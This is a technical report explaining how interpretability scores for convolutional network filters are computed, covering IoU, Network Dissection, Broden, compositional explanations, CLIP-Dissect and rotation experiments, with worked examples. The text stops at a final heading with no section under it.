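# Interpretability scores for the filters of convolutional networks: how they are computed and what they can show

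## What is a filter, and what would make one interpretable?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning program, used mostly for images, that passes a grid of pixels through a series of layers to produce an output such as "cat" or "kitchen". Most of the computation happens in filters, which are small pattern detectors whose numbers are learned in training, not set by a programmer. Since nobody chose what each filter should detect, researchers have to find out afterwards. Some have also proposed training methods meant to make filters easier to understand. Researchers use interpretability scores to test claims about what a filter detects or whether a training method made filters easier to understand. They run images through the network, record how one filter responds, and compute a score for that filter.

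### What a filter computes

A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the input. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath them and adds up the products. Fleuret, in *4.4. Convolutions*, a lecture handout, gives a one-dimensional case: the weights (3, 2) slid along the input (1, 2, 3, 4) produce (7, 12, 17), where the 7 is 3×1 + 2×2. The same handout has a 3×3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Its output is the sum of the right-hand pixels minus the sum of the left-hand ones, which is large wherever the image gets brighter from left to right. Here is that filter on a 5×5 image that is black (0) except for a white (1) block in one corner:

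```
image              output
0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0          0 1 1
0 0 0 1 1          0 2 2
0 0 0 1 1          0 3 3
0 0 0 1 1
```

The output grid is the filter's feature map, and each number in it is an activation. The 3s mark the places where the edge of the white block runs the full height of the filter. Networks commonly then replace negative values with zero (a step called ReLU), so a high activation means a strong response at that location and zero means no response.

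A layer holds many filters, each with its own feature map, and the next layer takes those maps as its input in place of pixels. In AlexNet, an early and much-studied network, the last convolutional layer has 256 filters, each with a 13×13 feature map, so it produces 43,264 activations for a single image. Many papers call a filter a "unit" or a "neuron", but *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of interpretability methods, uses "neuron" for a single element of a feature map. In this report, "filter" means one whole channel of a layer.

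Each activation depends on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. In the example above that is 3×3 pixels; a second layer of 3×3 filters on top would have a receptive field of 5×5. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general formula for a network without branches:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁

where kₗ is the width of the filters in layer l and sᵢ is the step by which layer i moves its filters. For AlexNet they arrive at 195 pixels and for the much deeper ResNet-152 at 1,507, so that in recent networks one activation can usually depend on the entire picture.

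In practice, pixels near the centre of a filter's receptive field have most of the effect on its activation. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured this by covering an image with an 11×11 patch at about 5,000 positions and recording how much the activation changed each time. In the last layer they examined, the region that affected the activation was about 72 pixels wide on average, although the architecture allowed 195. The position of a high value in a feature map therefore shows only roughly which part of the image caused it, and any score that uses location needs a rule for mapping positions back to the image.

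### Cat heads, and cat heads with legs

Suppose a photograph shows a cat with its head at the upper right and its legs along the bottom. Two filters from a late layer might give these (invented) feature maps:

```
heads only         heads and legs
0 1 8 9            0 1 8 9
0 0 7 8            0 0 7 8
0 0 0 1            0 0 0 1
1 0 0 0            7 6 1 7
```

The first filter has an obvious description. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) describe the second pattern as typical of what can happen in an ordinary network, and propose a training method to prevent it. A filter that responds strongly to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. A concept here is any visual category with a human name, such as lamp, wheel, striped or red.

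A filter that responds to both heads and legs could still, charitably, be described as "cat", but other mixtures have no common name. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows a unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. In the network Inception V3, *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) found a filter whose 100 most activating images included apples, sports scenes and a few net-like patterns. Another filter in the same layer responded to underwater scenes. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) says that work from 2017 was perhaps the first to explicitly identify such mixtures in convolutional classifiers, but *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already reported that many units in a network's late, fully connected layers respond to very different types of image. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural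 Networks* (2025) proposes splitting such a "polysemantic" filter into several, one for each concept.

### Why a few top images do not settle the matter

The usual way to inspect a filter is to run a large collection of images through the network, sort them by the filter's activation and look at the top few. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the concepts that one unit mixes together, still begins this way. This works well enough for finding a hypothesis, but it is weak evidence that a training method has made filters clearer, as the two feature maps above show. Both peak at 9, in the same cell. If a researcher sorts images by peak activation and crops around the peak, both filters yield the same picture of the same cat's head. The researcher would find the legs only by also looking at the 7s and 6s. A training method that made the response to heads somewhat stronger and left the response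 to legs unchanged would make the top images look more consistent without removing the mixture.

The top nine images from a test set of 50,000 are fewer than one in 5,000. *Feature Visualization* points out that real photographs let one look through the whole range of activations, but printed galleries rarely show that range. The top images can also make a unit with one meaning look as if it has several. Each unit in a network's final layer stands for one output class, so its meaning is known. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* found that the top nine images for such a unit usually included at least one from another class, although the test set had at least 50 images of the correct class.

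Even a consistent set of pictures may not show which concept a unit detects. The same paper describes a unit that responded to an odd assortment of objects. Most of the images shared a circular outline, vaguely like a pair of goggles, so it was unclear whether the unit detected those kinds of object or only the outline.

Researchers also choose how to rank the images before anyone looks at them. Suppose one image's feature map has a single 9 and fifteen 0s, and another's has sixteen 2s. The first ranks higher by peak value (9 against 2), but the second ranks higher by sum (32 against 9). *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) observes that papers differ in how they pick and display the top images, with little or no justification. It also acknowledges that its own labels, and the human checks on them, ignore lower-ranked images.

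Authors also choose which filters to print. *Feature Visualization* includes readable pictures for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of filters, and states that these pictures were hand-picked. If random mixtures can produce convincing pictures, a few convincing filters are weak evidence about the other 250 in a layer.

### Labelling by hand

One remedy is to have people examine every filter and to tally their answers. Zhou and colleagues did this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. For each filter, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most, each cropped to the region responsible. Workers described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. To check the workers' attention, the task included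 three images that did not activate the filter, and workers could not submit an answer unless they rejected all three. The filter's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme. In each layer, about 60% of filters had a precision above 75%.

The study compared two networks of identical architecture. One was trained to classify 1.3 million images from ImageNet, a collection organised by object, and the other to classify 2.4 million images of places. In both, filters in the early layers mostly responded to colours and simple elements, and filters in the late layers to objects. Surprisingly, the network trained on places had more object detectors than the one trained on objects, though its training labels named only scenes. Of the 256 filters in its last convolutional layer, 15 responded to buildings, six responded to lamps, each to a particular type, and 115 did not detect objects.

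Hand labeling has to be repeated for every new network, and two workers may use different words for the same theme. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, later showed labels from that study to new raters, who agreed with them for 194 of the 256 filters in the last layer but only 57 of the 96 in the first. The precision figure is also based only on how many of the 60 top images show a lamp, so it does not account for lamps elsewhere in the collection that the filter did not respond to.

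### Precision, recall and overlap

If someone has outlined the concept in the image beforehand, we can count both kinds of error. Suppose the outline of the cat's head covers the four cells at the upper right of the grid and the cell with the 1 beside them, and a cell counts as active if its activation is above 5. Precision is then the share of the active area that lies inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outlined area that is active. Both are based on area here, whereas the Mechanical Turk figure was based on a count of images. Intersection over union, or IoU, is the area that the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

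| Filter | Active cells | Cells shared with the head | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads only | 4 | 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Heads and legs | 7 | 4 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/8 = 0.50 |

Recall cannot tell these filters apart, and a filter that was active everywhere would have perfect recall. Precision alone would reward a filter that lit up a single cell of the head and missed the rest. IoU falls with either fault. The three quantities obey

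1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1,

so IoU is never higher than the lower of the other two.

The score depends on the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 5 to 7 removes the legs from the second filter's active region. Both filters then have the same three active cells, all on the head, and the same IoU of 0.60. The second filter is still polysemantic, but its score no longer reflects this.

Zhou and colleagues reported IoU, under its other name, the Jaccard index, for some of the objects their filters detected. Network Dissection later used it to score every filter in a network automatically.

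### Four things a score may measure

Matching an outlined concept is only one of the things that authors mean when they call a filter interpretable.

- A filter matches a named concept if the regions where it is active coincide with regions that people have labelled with one word, such as "lamp".
- It is consistent in location if its strongest activation falls on the same spot of the object in image after image, whether or not that spot has a name; location instability is a measure of how far it strays.
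- It prefers one class if images of a single output category activate it strongly and images of the others hardly do.
- It is predictable if a person who has seen some of its responses can tell which new images will activate it, something that only tests with observers measure directly.

These can give different results for the same filter. A lamp detector in a network for scenes may match its concept closely but respond to several classes, because bedrooms and living rooms both contain lamps. Zhang and colleagues would consider that a flaw, since their training method pushes each filter towards one part of one category. Similarly, the labelled images behind Bau and colleagues' score don't distinguish left eyes from right eyes, so a filter that responds to both can be a perfect eye detector. Zhang and colleagues' method penalises a filter that is active in two places on the same object, and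 they expect the left and right eyes to end up with separate filters. Both choices are defensible, but a method that does well on one measure may not do well on the other.

These scores are meant for comparing two versions of a network. A researcher trains one architecture twice on the same images, once in the ordinary way and once with the method under test, then scores the filters of the same layer in both networks. Zhang and colleagues set up their experiments this way, with ordinary and modified versions of AlexNet and three VGG networks. Each filter gets its own score, but the filters usually can't be compared one to one. When two networks start from different random weights, the thirteenth filter of one has no connection to the thirteenth filter of the other, so researchers can only compare the layer's average score or the number of its filters that pass some cut-off.

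## How does Network Dissection score a filter?

Network Dissection scores a filter by how well its activations outline a single concept in photographs. Bau and colleagues run a trained network over a large set of images labelled for more than a thousand concepts. They mark where the filter is strongly active and compute the intersection over union (IoU) between that region and each concept's labelled region. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the filter's label. The procedure only runs the network forwards, so it needs no extra training and works on any convolutional layer.

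### Broden

The labelled images are called Broden, for "broadly and densely labelled". Bau and colleagues assembled them from five existing datasets, and Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, who reused the collection, put its size at over 60,000 images. It has six categories of concept:

| Category | Source | Average images per class | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | ADE and Pascal-Context | 491 | 584 |
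| Scene | ADE | 38 | 468 |
| Part | ADE and Pascal-Part | 854 | 234 |
| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | 47 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | 32 |
| Colour | generated by a program | 59,250 | 11 |

The source datasets use different vocabularies, so Bau and colleagues merged labels that share a synonym, ignoring 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They also dropped positional distinctions, such as "left" and "top", and any label with fewer than ten images. One pixel can carry several labels: a black pixel that Pascal-Part marks as "left front cat leg" counts in Broden as "cat", "leg" and "black". Most labels mark individual pixels, but a scene or texture label covers the whole image.

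The class counts in the table add up to 1,376, but Bau and colleagues describe scoring one filter as 1,197 segmentation tasks. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the paper, also gives 1,197 as the total for the same table. Some names probably appear in more than one category. Fong and Vedaldi count 682 concepts with pixel-level labels, whereas the table's objects, parts, materials and colours add up to 861. The difference is 179, the same as the gap between 1,376 and 1,197, so the double counting must be in those four categories. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released supports this explanation, since it assigns each label a "primary category", which would be unnecessary if every label had only one. A door, for example, could be an object in a picture of a room and a part in a picture of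 a car. If this inference from the numbers and the code is right, Broden has 1,197 distinct concepts and 1,376 pairings of a concept with a category.

### From feature map to mask

For each filter k and each image x, the method records the feature map A_k(x). In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, with its 13×13 maps, 60,000 images yield about 10 million activations per filter. The method then sets a threshold T_k for that filter such that

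P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005,

where a_k is an activation drawn from any location in any image. About 50,000 of the 10 million activations exceed the threshold, which is less than one per image on average. They may be spread thinly or bunched together in a few hundred images.

Each filter needs its own threshold because filters work on different scales. An activation of 5 may be common in one filter and never occur in another. As a result, every filter is active over the same small share of the dataset, even if it detects nothing in particular. One script in the released code sets this share to 1% by default instead of 0.5%, so anyone who reruns the code should check the setting.

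A 13×13 grid is far coarser than the outlines in Broden, so the next step enlarges the feature map to the resolution of the labels. Bilinear interpolation fills in the gaps with weighted averages. For a point that lies a fraction u of the way across and v of the way down between four neighbouring cells, with a and b above c and d, the enlarged value is

S = (1−u)(1−v)a + u(1−v)b + (1−u)v·c + uv·d.

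To map positions back to the image, Bau and colleagues place each cell's value at the centre of its receptive field and then interpolate. The mask M_k(x) contains every pixel where the enlarged map S_k(x) ≥ T_k. If neighbouring cells have values 1 and 8 and the threshold is 5, the edge of the mask falls 4/7 of the way from the 1 to the 8. Fong and Vedaldi apply the threshold before enlarging the map, so their masks have slightly different edges.

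### The overlap score

Let L_c(x) be the set of pixels in image x that carry the label c. The score of filter k for concept c is

IoU(k,c) = Σₓ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

The bars denote the number of pixels. The sums run only over images that have at least one label from the same category as c, because no source dataset covers all six categories. For example, pictures in the textures dataset have no object labels. If one of them contained a lamp, a lamp filter's correct detection would count as an error, so the sums for objects leave these pictures out.

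The rule excludes whole images but not individual pixels. If annotators labelled some objects in an image but overlooked a lamp, a filter that responds to the lamp still gets a lower score. According to a comment in the released code, ignoring such unlabelled pixels "does not work that well".

Suppose the images with object labels contain 10 million pixels. A filter's mask covers 50,000 of them, the label "lamp" covers 30,000, and the two share 10,000. The union is 50,000 + 30,000 − 10,000 = 70,000 pixels, so

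IoU = 10,000 / 70,000 ≈ 0.14.

The filter's precision is 0.20, since a fifth of its active area lies on lamps, and its recall is 0.33. The IoU cannot reach 1 here because the mask is larger than all the lamps together. Even if the mask covered every lamp completely, the IoU would be 30,000 / 50,000 = 0.60.

The cut-off for calling a filter a concept detector is an IoU of 0.04, which in this example takes an overlap of about 3,080 pixels. A mask of the same size scattered at random would share about 150 pixels with the lamps and score roughly 0.002, so a filter at the cut-off scores about twenty times higher than chance. However, about 94% of its active area is on something other than lamps. A "lamp detector" in this sense has a clear statistical preference for lamps but does not necessarily respond only to them.

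### Pooling pixels or averaging images

The formula adds up pixels over the whole dataset and divides once. Another way would be to compute an IoU for every image and average them, but this can give a very different answer. Three invented images show why:

| Image | Lamp pixels | Active pixels | Shared pixels | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a lamp | 20,000 | 18,000 | 15,000 | 0.65 |
| Room with a distant lamp | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
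| Street without a lamp | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All three pooled | 20,400 | 18,100 | 15,000 | 0.64 |

The plain average of the three per-image scores is 0.22, a third of the pooled score. The pooled score is also an average of the per-image scores, but it weights each image by the size of its union, so the close-up almost entirely determines it. If a filter finds large lamps, missing all the small ones barely lowers its pooled score. The plain average gives every image the same weight, so a stray response of 100 pixels in the street lowers it as much as a complete miss. It also needs a rule for images with no lamp and no activity, where the IoU is 0/0.

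The score also depends on which images are included. Fong and Vedaldi's formula sums only over images that contain the concept. If 30,000 of the 50,000 active pixels in the lamp example were in images without lamps, the formula would exclude them, and the filter would score 10,000 / 40,000 = 0.25 instead of 0.14. Both numbers are a "dataset-wide IoU", but only the lower one is reduced by responses in images without lamps.

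### Detectors and unique detectors

A filter may pass the cut-off for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring one, so each filter has at most one label in their counts. To summarise a layer, they count how many different concepts have at least one detector, and call this the number of unique detectors. If a layer has five lamp detectors, two wheel detectors and a sky detector, it has eight detectors and three unique detectors.

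The two counts can differ widely. A results page from MIT CSAIL, where Bau and colleagues developed the method, lists 101 of the 384 filters in one layer as detectors, but they cover only 38 concepts. The page also lists filters labelled "wheel", "tree" and "sky" with an IoU of 0.03, which is just below the cut-off, so they add to neither count. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes how many filters qualify but leaves the ranking of networks stable.

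Counting concepts prevents a network from raising its total by learning the same detector repeatedly. But the count ignores how well each detector matches its concept, so an IoU of 0.05 counts the same as one of 0.30. A sample script in the released code for summarising results also overstates the overall number of unique detectors, because it adds up the detectors in each category, including duplicates.

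### A segmentation network in place of human labels

The original method works only on images that people have labelled in detail. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) removed this restriction by using a segmentation network, a second neural network trained on labelled scenes, to outline concepts in any photograph. *GAN Dissection* (2018) had already compared filters with segmentations in this way for networks that generate images.

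The IoU formula stays the same, but several of its inputs change. The threshold lets through the top 1% of activations, twice as many as before. The images come from the validation set of the network under study, so the filters are tested on the kind of image the network was built for. There are 335 object classes, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, but no scenes or textures. (These add up to 1,823, although the paper gives 1,825.) Most of the parts are the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around an object, which were added for each object class. If every class received all four, these halves make up 1,340 of the 1,452 parts.

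The labels are now less reliable, since the segmentation network's mean IoU against human labels was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A filter's score can fall because the filter detects a chair that the segmentation network missed, or rise because both make the same mistake.

In the 2020 study, a filter in a scene-classification network matched "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. The filter's peak activation alone distinguished aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, with both groups given equal weight. So a filter can have a low IoU and still be good at detecting whether the concept is somewhere in the picture, because IoU also measures how well the filter matches the outline, which is hard with a 14×14 feature map.

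### Formulas in place of single concepts

A single label poorly describes a filter that is polysemantic or that detects something the dataset has no label for. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, keep the masks, the 0.5% threshold and the IoU, but match each filter to a logical formula that combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT. These operators act on pixels, so "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers every pixel labelled water or river, except those also labelled blue.

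Trying every formula would take too long, because the 1,105 concepts that Mu and Andreas used and three ways to join them give about 12 billion formulas of length three alone. Mu and Andreas instead use beam search, which starts from the ten best single concepts, extends each by one more concept in every possible way, keeps the ten best results and repeats until the formula reaches a set length. The search can miss the best formula if its first few terms don't score well by themselves. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) devised an algorithm that always finds the best formula. They reported that 10–40% of the formulas from beam search were not optimal when concepts overlapped.

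Mu and Andreas scored the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts, as in ordinary Network Dissection, and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One filter had the label "bullring" and an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula that included bullrings, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds but excluded football fields raised its IoU to 0.17, so "bullring" was a poor name for what the filter did.

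Some increase was inevitable, though, because the single concepts remain available and a longer formula can only be chosen if it scores higher. A higher score also doesn't mean that the filter has one coherent meaning. Suppose the lamp filter from the worked example also shares 6,000 pixels with another label, "candle", which covers 20,000 pixels and never overlaps "lamp". The formula "lamp OR candle" then scores 16,000 / 84,000 = 0.19, up from 0.14. If the second concept were "tennis court" with the same pixel counts, the score would rise by just as much. IoU measures how well the formula describes the filter, but a person still has to judge whether the formula makes sense as a concept.

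Mu and Andreas judged 128 filters by hand and found a meaningful combination of concepts in 69% of them and at least some unrelated concepts in the other 31%. Some of the meaningful combinations joined words with little in common. One filter matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which Mu and Andreas interpreted as a detector of vertical rails, a concept that Broden lacks. This interpretation is plausible, but it comes from looking at pictures, the step that the automatic score was meant to replace.

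Both the original method and Compositional Explanations use only a filter's highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides the activations into ranges by clustering and searches for a formula for each range. This could reveal a filter that responds strongly to one thing and moderately to another, such as the cat filter whose activations of 6 and 7 were on the legs.

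### CLIP-Dissect: no outlines at all

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, do without pixel labels. They use CLIP, a pair of networks that learned from images and their captions to turn pictures and phrases into lists of numbers. If a phrase fits a picture, the two lists are similar. The method has three steps:

1. For every image i and every candidate concept j, compute P(i,j), the inner product of CLIP's numbers for the image and for the concept. A high value means that CLIP finds the concept a good description of the image.
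2. For every image, reduce the filter's feature map to one number, its mean.
3. Label the filter with the concept whose column of P is most similar to the filter's list of means.

The third step depends heavily on the measure of similarity. Oikarinen and Weng tried four, and the plain cosine between the two lists did poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the filter. Their preferred measure is a refinement of

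log p(c | B) − λ log p(c),

where B is the set of images that activate the filter most, p(c | B) is how well concept c fits that set according to CLIP, and λ sets how strongly the second term counts against concepts that fit almost any image. The refined version lets an image belong to B by degrees, so there is no sharp line between top images and the rest.

The probe images no longer need labels, and the concepts can come from any list of words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly use the 20,000 most common English words. Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 took them four minutes.

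However, CLIP-Dissect discards location in step 2. It reduces the maps of the two cat filters, one for heads and one for heads and legs, to means of 2.2 and 3.4, which don't show where in the picture each filter was active. If lamps nearly always stand on tables in the probe images, CLIP-Dissect has little information to separate a lamp filter from a table filter, whereas IoU can distinguish them. Oikarinen and Weng also acknowledge that the method sometimes picks a higher-level concept than the filter warrants. Its similarity score is not an IoU, so the 0.04 cut-off doesn't apply, and its labels can't simply be added to a count of unique detectors.

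To compare the two methods, Oikarinen and Weng labelled the final-layer units of a scene-classification network, where the correct label for each unit is its class name. On the 267 classes whose names appear in Broden, CLIP-Dissect gave the exact name for 58% and Network Dissection for 44%, using the same images and list of concepts. The test suits CLIP-Dissect rather well, because a final-layer unit produces one number per image and the label doesn't have to match a location. The result is weaker evidence about filters in the convolutional layers.

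### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still developing Compositional Explanations, though the clearest evidence of this comes from one group. In the May 2026 version of their paper on optimal formulas, La Rosa and Gilpin still use the masks and IoU from Bau and colleagues and call the 0.005 threshold common. Their 2025 paper, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, combines the formulas with the idea behind the 2020 version. Its segmentation network accepts any concept a user types in, so the vocabulary is no longer fixed when the network is trained. La Rosa and Gilpin compared the network's labels with human ones on 512 filters, splitting the activations into five ranges. For the strongest activations, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the network's labels and 0.070 with human ones. For the weakest, it was 0.212 and 0.219 respectively. Each figure measures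 overlap with a different set of outlines, so a higher one does not show that its labels are more accurate.

The same study uses the 2020 method as a baseline, updated with a newer segmentation network and extended to formulas. The original version with single concepts is now mainly the definition on which the others build. La Rosa and Gilpin also list Oikarinen and Weng's work among the most popular ways of describing neurons in vision networks, but a citation is weaker evidence of use than an experiment. They treat such text-based methods as complementary to their own, since those methods don't measure whether a filter is active in the same place as the concept.

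## What has Network Dissection shown about different ways of training?

Bau and colleagues first used their score to check the assumption behind it, that single filters are the right things to label. They then compared networks that differed in random seed, regularisation, training data, task, architecture and width. Most of these comparisons date from 2017 and used one trained network per condition.

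### The rotation test

A layer with 256 filters outputs 256 activations at every location. These are the coordinates of a point in a space with 256 axes, one for each filter. The next layer takes weighted sums of these activations, so a network could store a concept in a mixture of many filters just as well as in a single one. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found no difference in meaning between single units in the high layers and random mixtures of them, and suggested that the space as a whole carries the meaning.

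If they were right, replacing the filters with random mixtures should change which concepts the layer detects but not how many. If training instead lines up concepts with individual filters, the number should fall. To find out, Bau and colleagues multiplied the activations a at every location by a random rotation matrix Q, which gives a new set of 256 channels,

r = Qa.

A rotation keeps all distances and angles, and its transpose undoes it exactly: a = Qᵀr. Here is a rotation by 45° in an invented layer with only two filters, where the new channels are (lamp + sky)/√2 and (sky − lamp)/√2:

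| Object at the location | Lamp filter | Sky filter | New channel 1 | New channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| Sky | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

After the rotation, channel 1 responds equally to lamps and sky, while channel 2 still detects sky, so the layer has lost one of its two detectors. With 256 filters, each new channel combines all of them, with a typical weight of about 1/16, so one filter rarely dominates.

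The test used the fifth and last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. After the complete rotation, the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. With partial rotations, the number of unique detectors fell steadily as the angle grew. In the journal version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the complete rotation ten times on two other AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places365, a similar collection with 365 scene categories. Both networks lost many detectors. The Places365 network lost more, but it also had more before the rotation.

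The filters are therefore much better aligned with Broden's concepts than random directions are. After the rotation, there were still a fifth as many unique detectors as before, so a random mixture of filters occasionally matches a concept.

The disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues is probably because the two groups judged units differently. According to Fong and Vedaldi, the 2013 result came from looking at the image patches that most activated each random mixture. Zhou and colleagues show a case where that would mislead. The top patches for one rotated channel are consistently heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single filter for heads. As with the two cat filters earlier, the top images don't show how the channel responds to other images.

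### Equal accuracy with fewer detectors

Qᵀ undoes the rotation, so a network that applies Qᵀ to the rotated layer's output and then continues as before gives the same answers as the original. Its accuracy is therefore the same, although the rotated layer has lost most of its detectors.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network can learn from a rotated layer without being given Qᵀ. They took an AlexNet trained on Places365, froze everything up to the pooling step after the fifth convolutional layer, and retrained the three remaining layers from random weights. These layers received the frozen output unchanged in one condition and randomly rotated in the other. The original network's accuracy was 50.3%. Retraining raised it to 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

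The close agreement is unsurprising, because the first retrained layer is fully connected and its weights can undo the rotation. If weights W suit the original activations a, then WQᵀ gives the same outputs from the rotated activations Qa, since WQᵀ(Qa) = Wa. The experiment confirms that ordinary training finds such weights.

Interpretability has to be measured separately from accuracy, because one network can have a fifth as many unique detectors as another that is equally accurate. The test does not show how often equally accurate networks differ in interpretability after ordinary training, which does not include random rotations.

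Across ordinary networks, having more unique object detectors does tend to go with higher accuracy on new image collections. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the last convolutional layer's activations from many networks, using three new collections, and found that its accuracy correlated positively with the number of unique object detectors. However, the networks formed two clusters, and those trained on human labels had both more object detectors and higher accuracy than those trained without labels. Much of the correlation could come from that difference. In the 2017 paper, Bau and colleagues had already found an exception on a collection of images of human actions. Activations from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet gave the highest accuracy, although the same architecture trained on Places365 had more unique object detectors.

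### Concepts that need several filters

The rotation test compares filters with random directions, but there may be particular directions that match concepts better than any single filter. Fong and Vedaldi looked for them with a method they call Net2Vec. For each concept, they learned one weight w_k per filter and predicted that a pixel belongs to the concept if

σ( Σ_k w_k · [A_k > T_k] ) > ½.

The bracket is 1 where filter k exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. They learned the weights and chose the best single filter on one part of Broden, then computed the IoU on another, so neither the weighted combination nor the single filter had the advantage of being fitted to the test images.

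The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter in AlexNet. The segmentation task was to outline the concept, and the classification task was to tell whether it was anywhere in the image.

| Convolutional layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| Second | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| Third | 84.0% | 85.0% |
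| Fourth | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| Fifth | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Even for colours, combinations did up to four times as well as single filters. In principle a combination can always match the best filter by giving all the others a weight of zero, so the cases where it did worse are failures of learning. Fong and Vedaldi traced these failures mostly to concepts with fewer than 100 training images and to objects that cover less than 1% of the picture. Small objects are especially hard to outline in the coarse maps of the later layers, which may partly explain the falling segmentation figures.

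Most concepts needed a moderate number of filters. In the fifth layer, segmentation was best with 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification stopped improving by about 50 filters for most categories, but scenes needed only about 15.

Individual filters also responded to several concepts. Filter 66 in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. One could call it an animal-torso detector, but Network Dissection would give it only one label. In segmentation, about 15% of first-layer filters were the best single filter for at least 20 concepts, while many filters in the other layers were not the best for any concept.

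Fong and Vedaldi also computed the IoU image by image and found that the best single filter for a concept scored 0 on many images that contained the concept, often because none of the filter's activations reached the threshold. A concept detector can therefore miss many instances of its concept.

These results are consistent with the rotation test, because a direction fitted to a concept can beat a single filter even if a random direction usually does worse. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* cites further work in which researchers found directions for single features by dimensionality reduction, which searches for the main patterns in the activations. Single-filter scores and fitted combinations also partly agree, since filters with a higher IoU tended to receive a larger weight in the combination for about 82% of concepts in the fifth layer. The number of detectors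 is therefore a fair measure of how far concepts line up with single filters, but a poor measure of how many concepts a layer represents.

### Rotation in layers without a ReLU

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, offer an explanation for the special status of filters. They worked out which linear changes to a layer have the same effect when made before ReLU, the step that replaces negative values with zero, as some linear change made after it. The only such changes are reordering the filters and multiplying each filter by a positive number.

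A rotation before ReLU cannot be replaced by a linear change after it. Suppose two filters give (3, −1) at one location and (3, −2) at another. ReLU turns both into (3, 0). If the 45° rotation from the earlier table comes first, the results after ReLU are (1.4, 0) and (0.7, 0). No linear change could turn (3, 0) into both of these. In a layer without ReLU, a later linear step can undo any reversible mixture of the filters, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer the filters over other directions.

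Godfrey and colleagues therefore predicted that a rotation would reduce the number of detectors only where a ReLU follows the layer. They repeated the test on three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was a ResNet-50, whose blocks each add their result to their input and then apply a ReLU. The share of its filters that counted as detectors fell with rotation, as in AlexNet. They removed this last ReLU from a second ResNet-50, and the share stayed flat. The third network was ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022 that also lacks this ReLU, and its share rose with rotation.

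This is good evidence that the 2017 result does not hold for every convolutional network. In the block outputs of ConvNeXt, random mixtures of filters matched concepts more often than individual filters did, so scoring each filter separately gives little information about what the layer represents. Both networks without the last ReLU also had far fewer detectors than the ordinary ResNet-50.

The evidence about the cause is weaker. Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified ResNet-50 themselves but downloaded the ordinary one, so the two may differ in more than the ReLU. The theory also does not explain why rotation increased the number of detectors in ConvNeXt and in a layer inside the blocks of the modified ResNet-50. It suggests that the number should not change.

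In the retraining experiment on AlexNet, the rotation came after the ReLU, where the next layer could compensate for it. Godfrey and colleagues instead inserted a random rotation before the ReLU in a small network and retrained the later layers. The network lost more accuracy than when they only reordered and rescaled the filters.

### Seeds, dropout and training time

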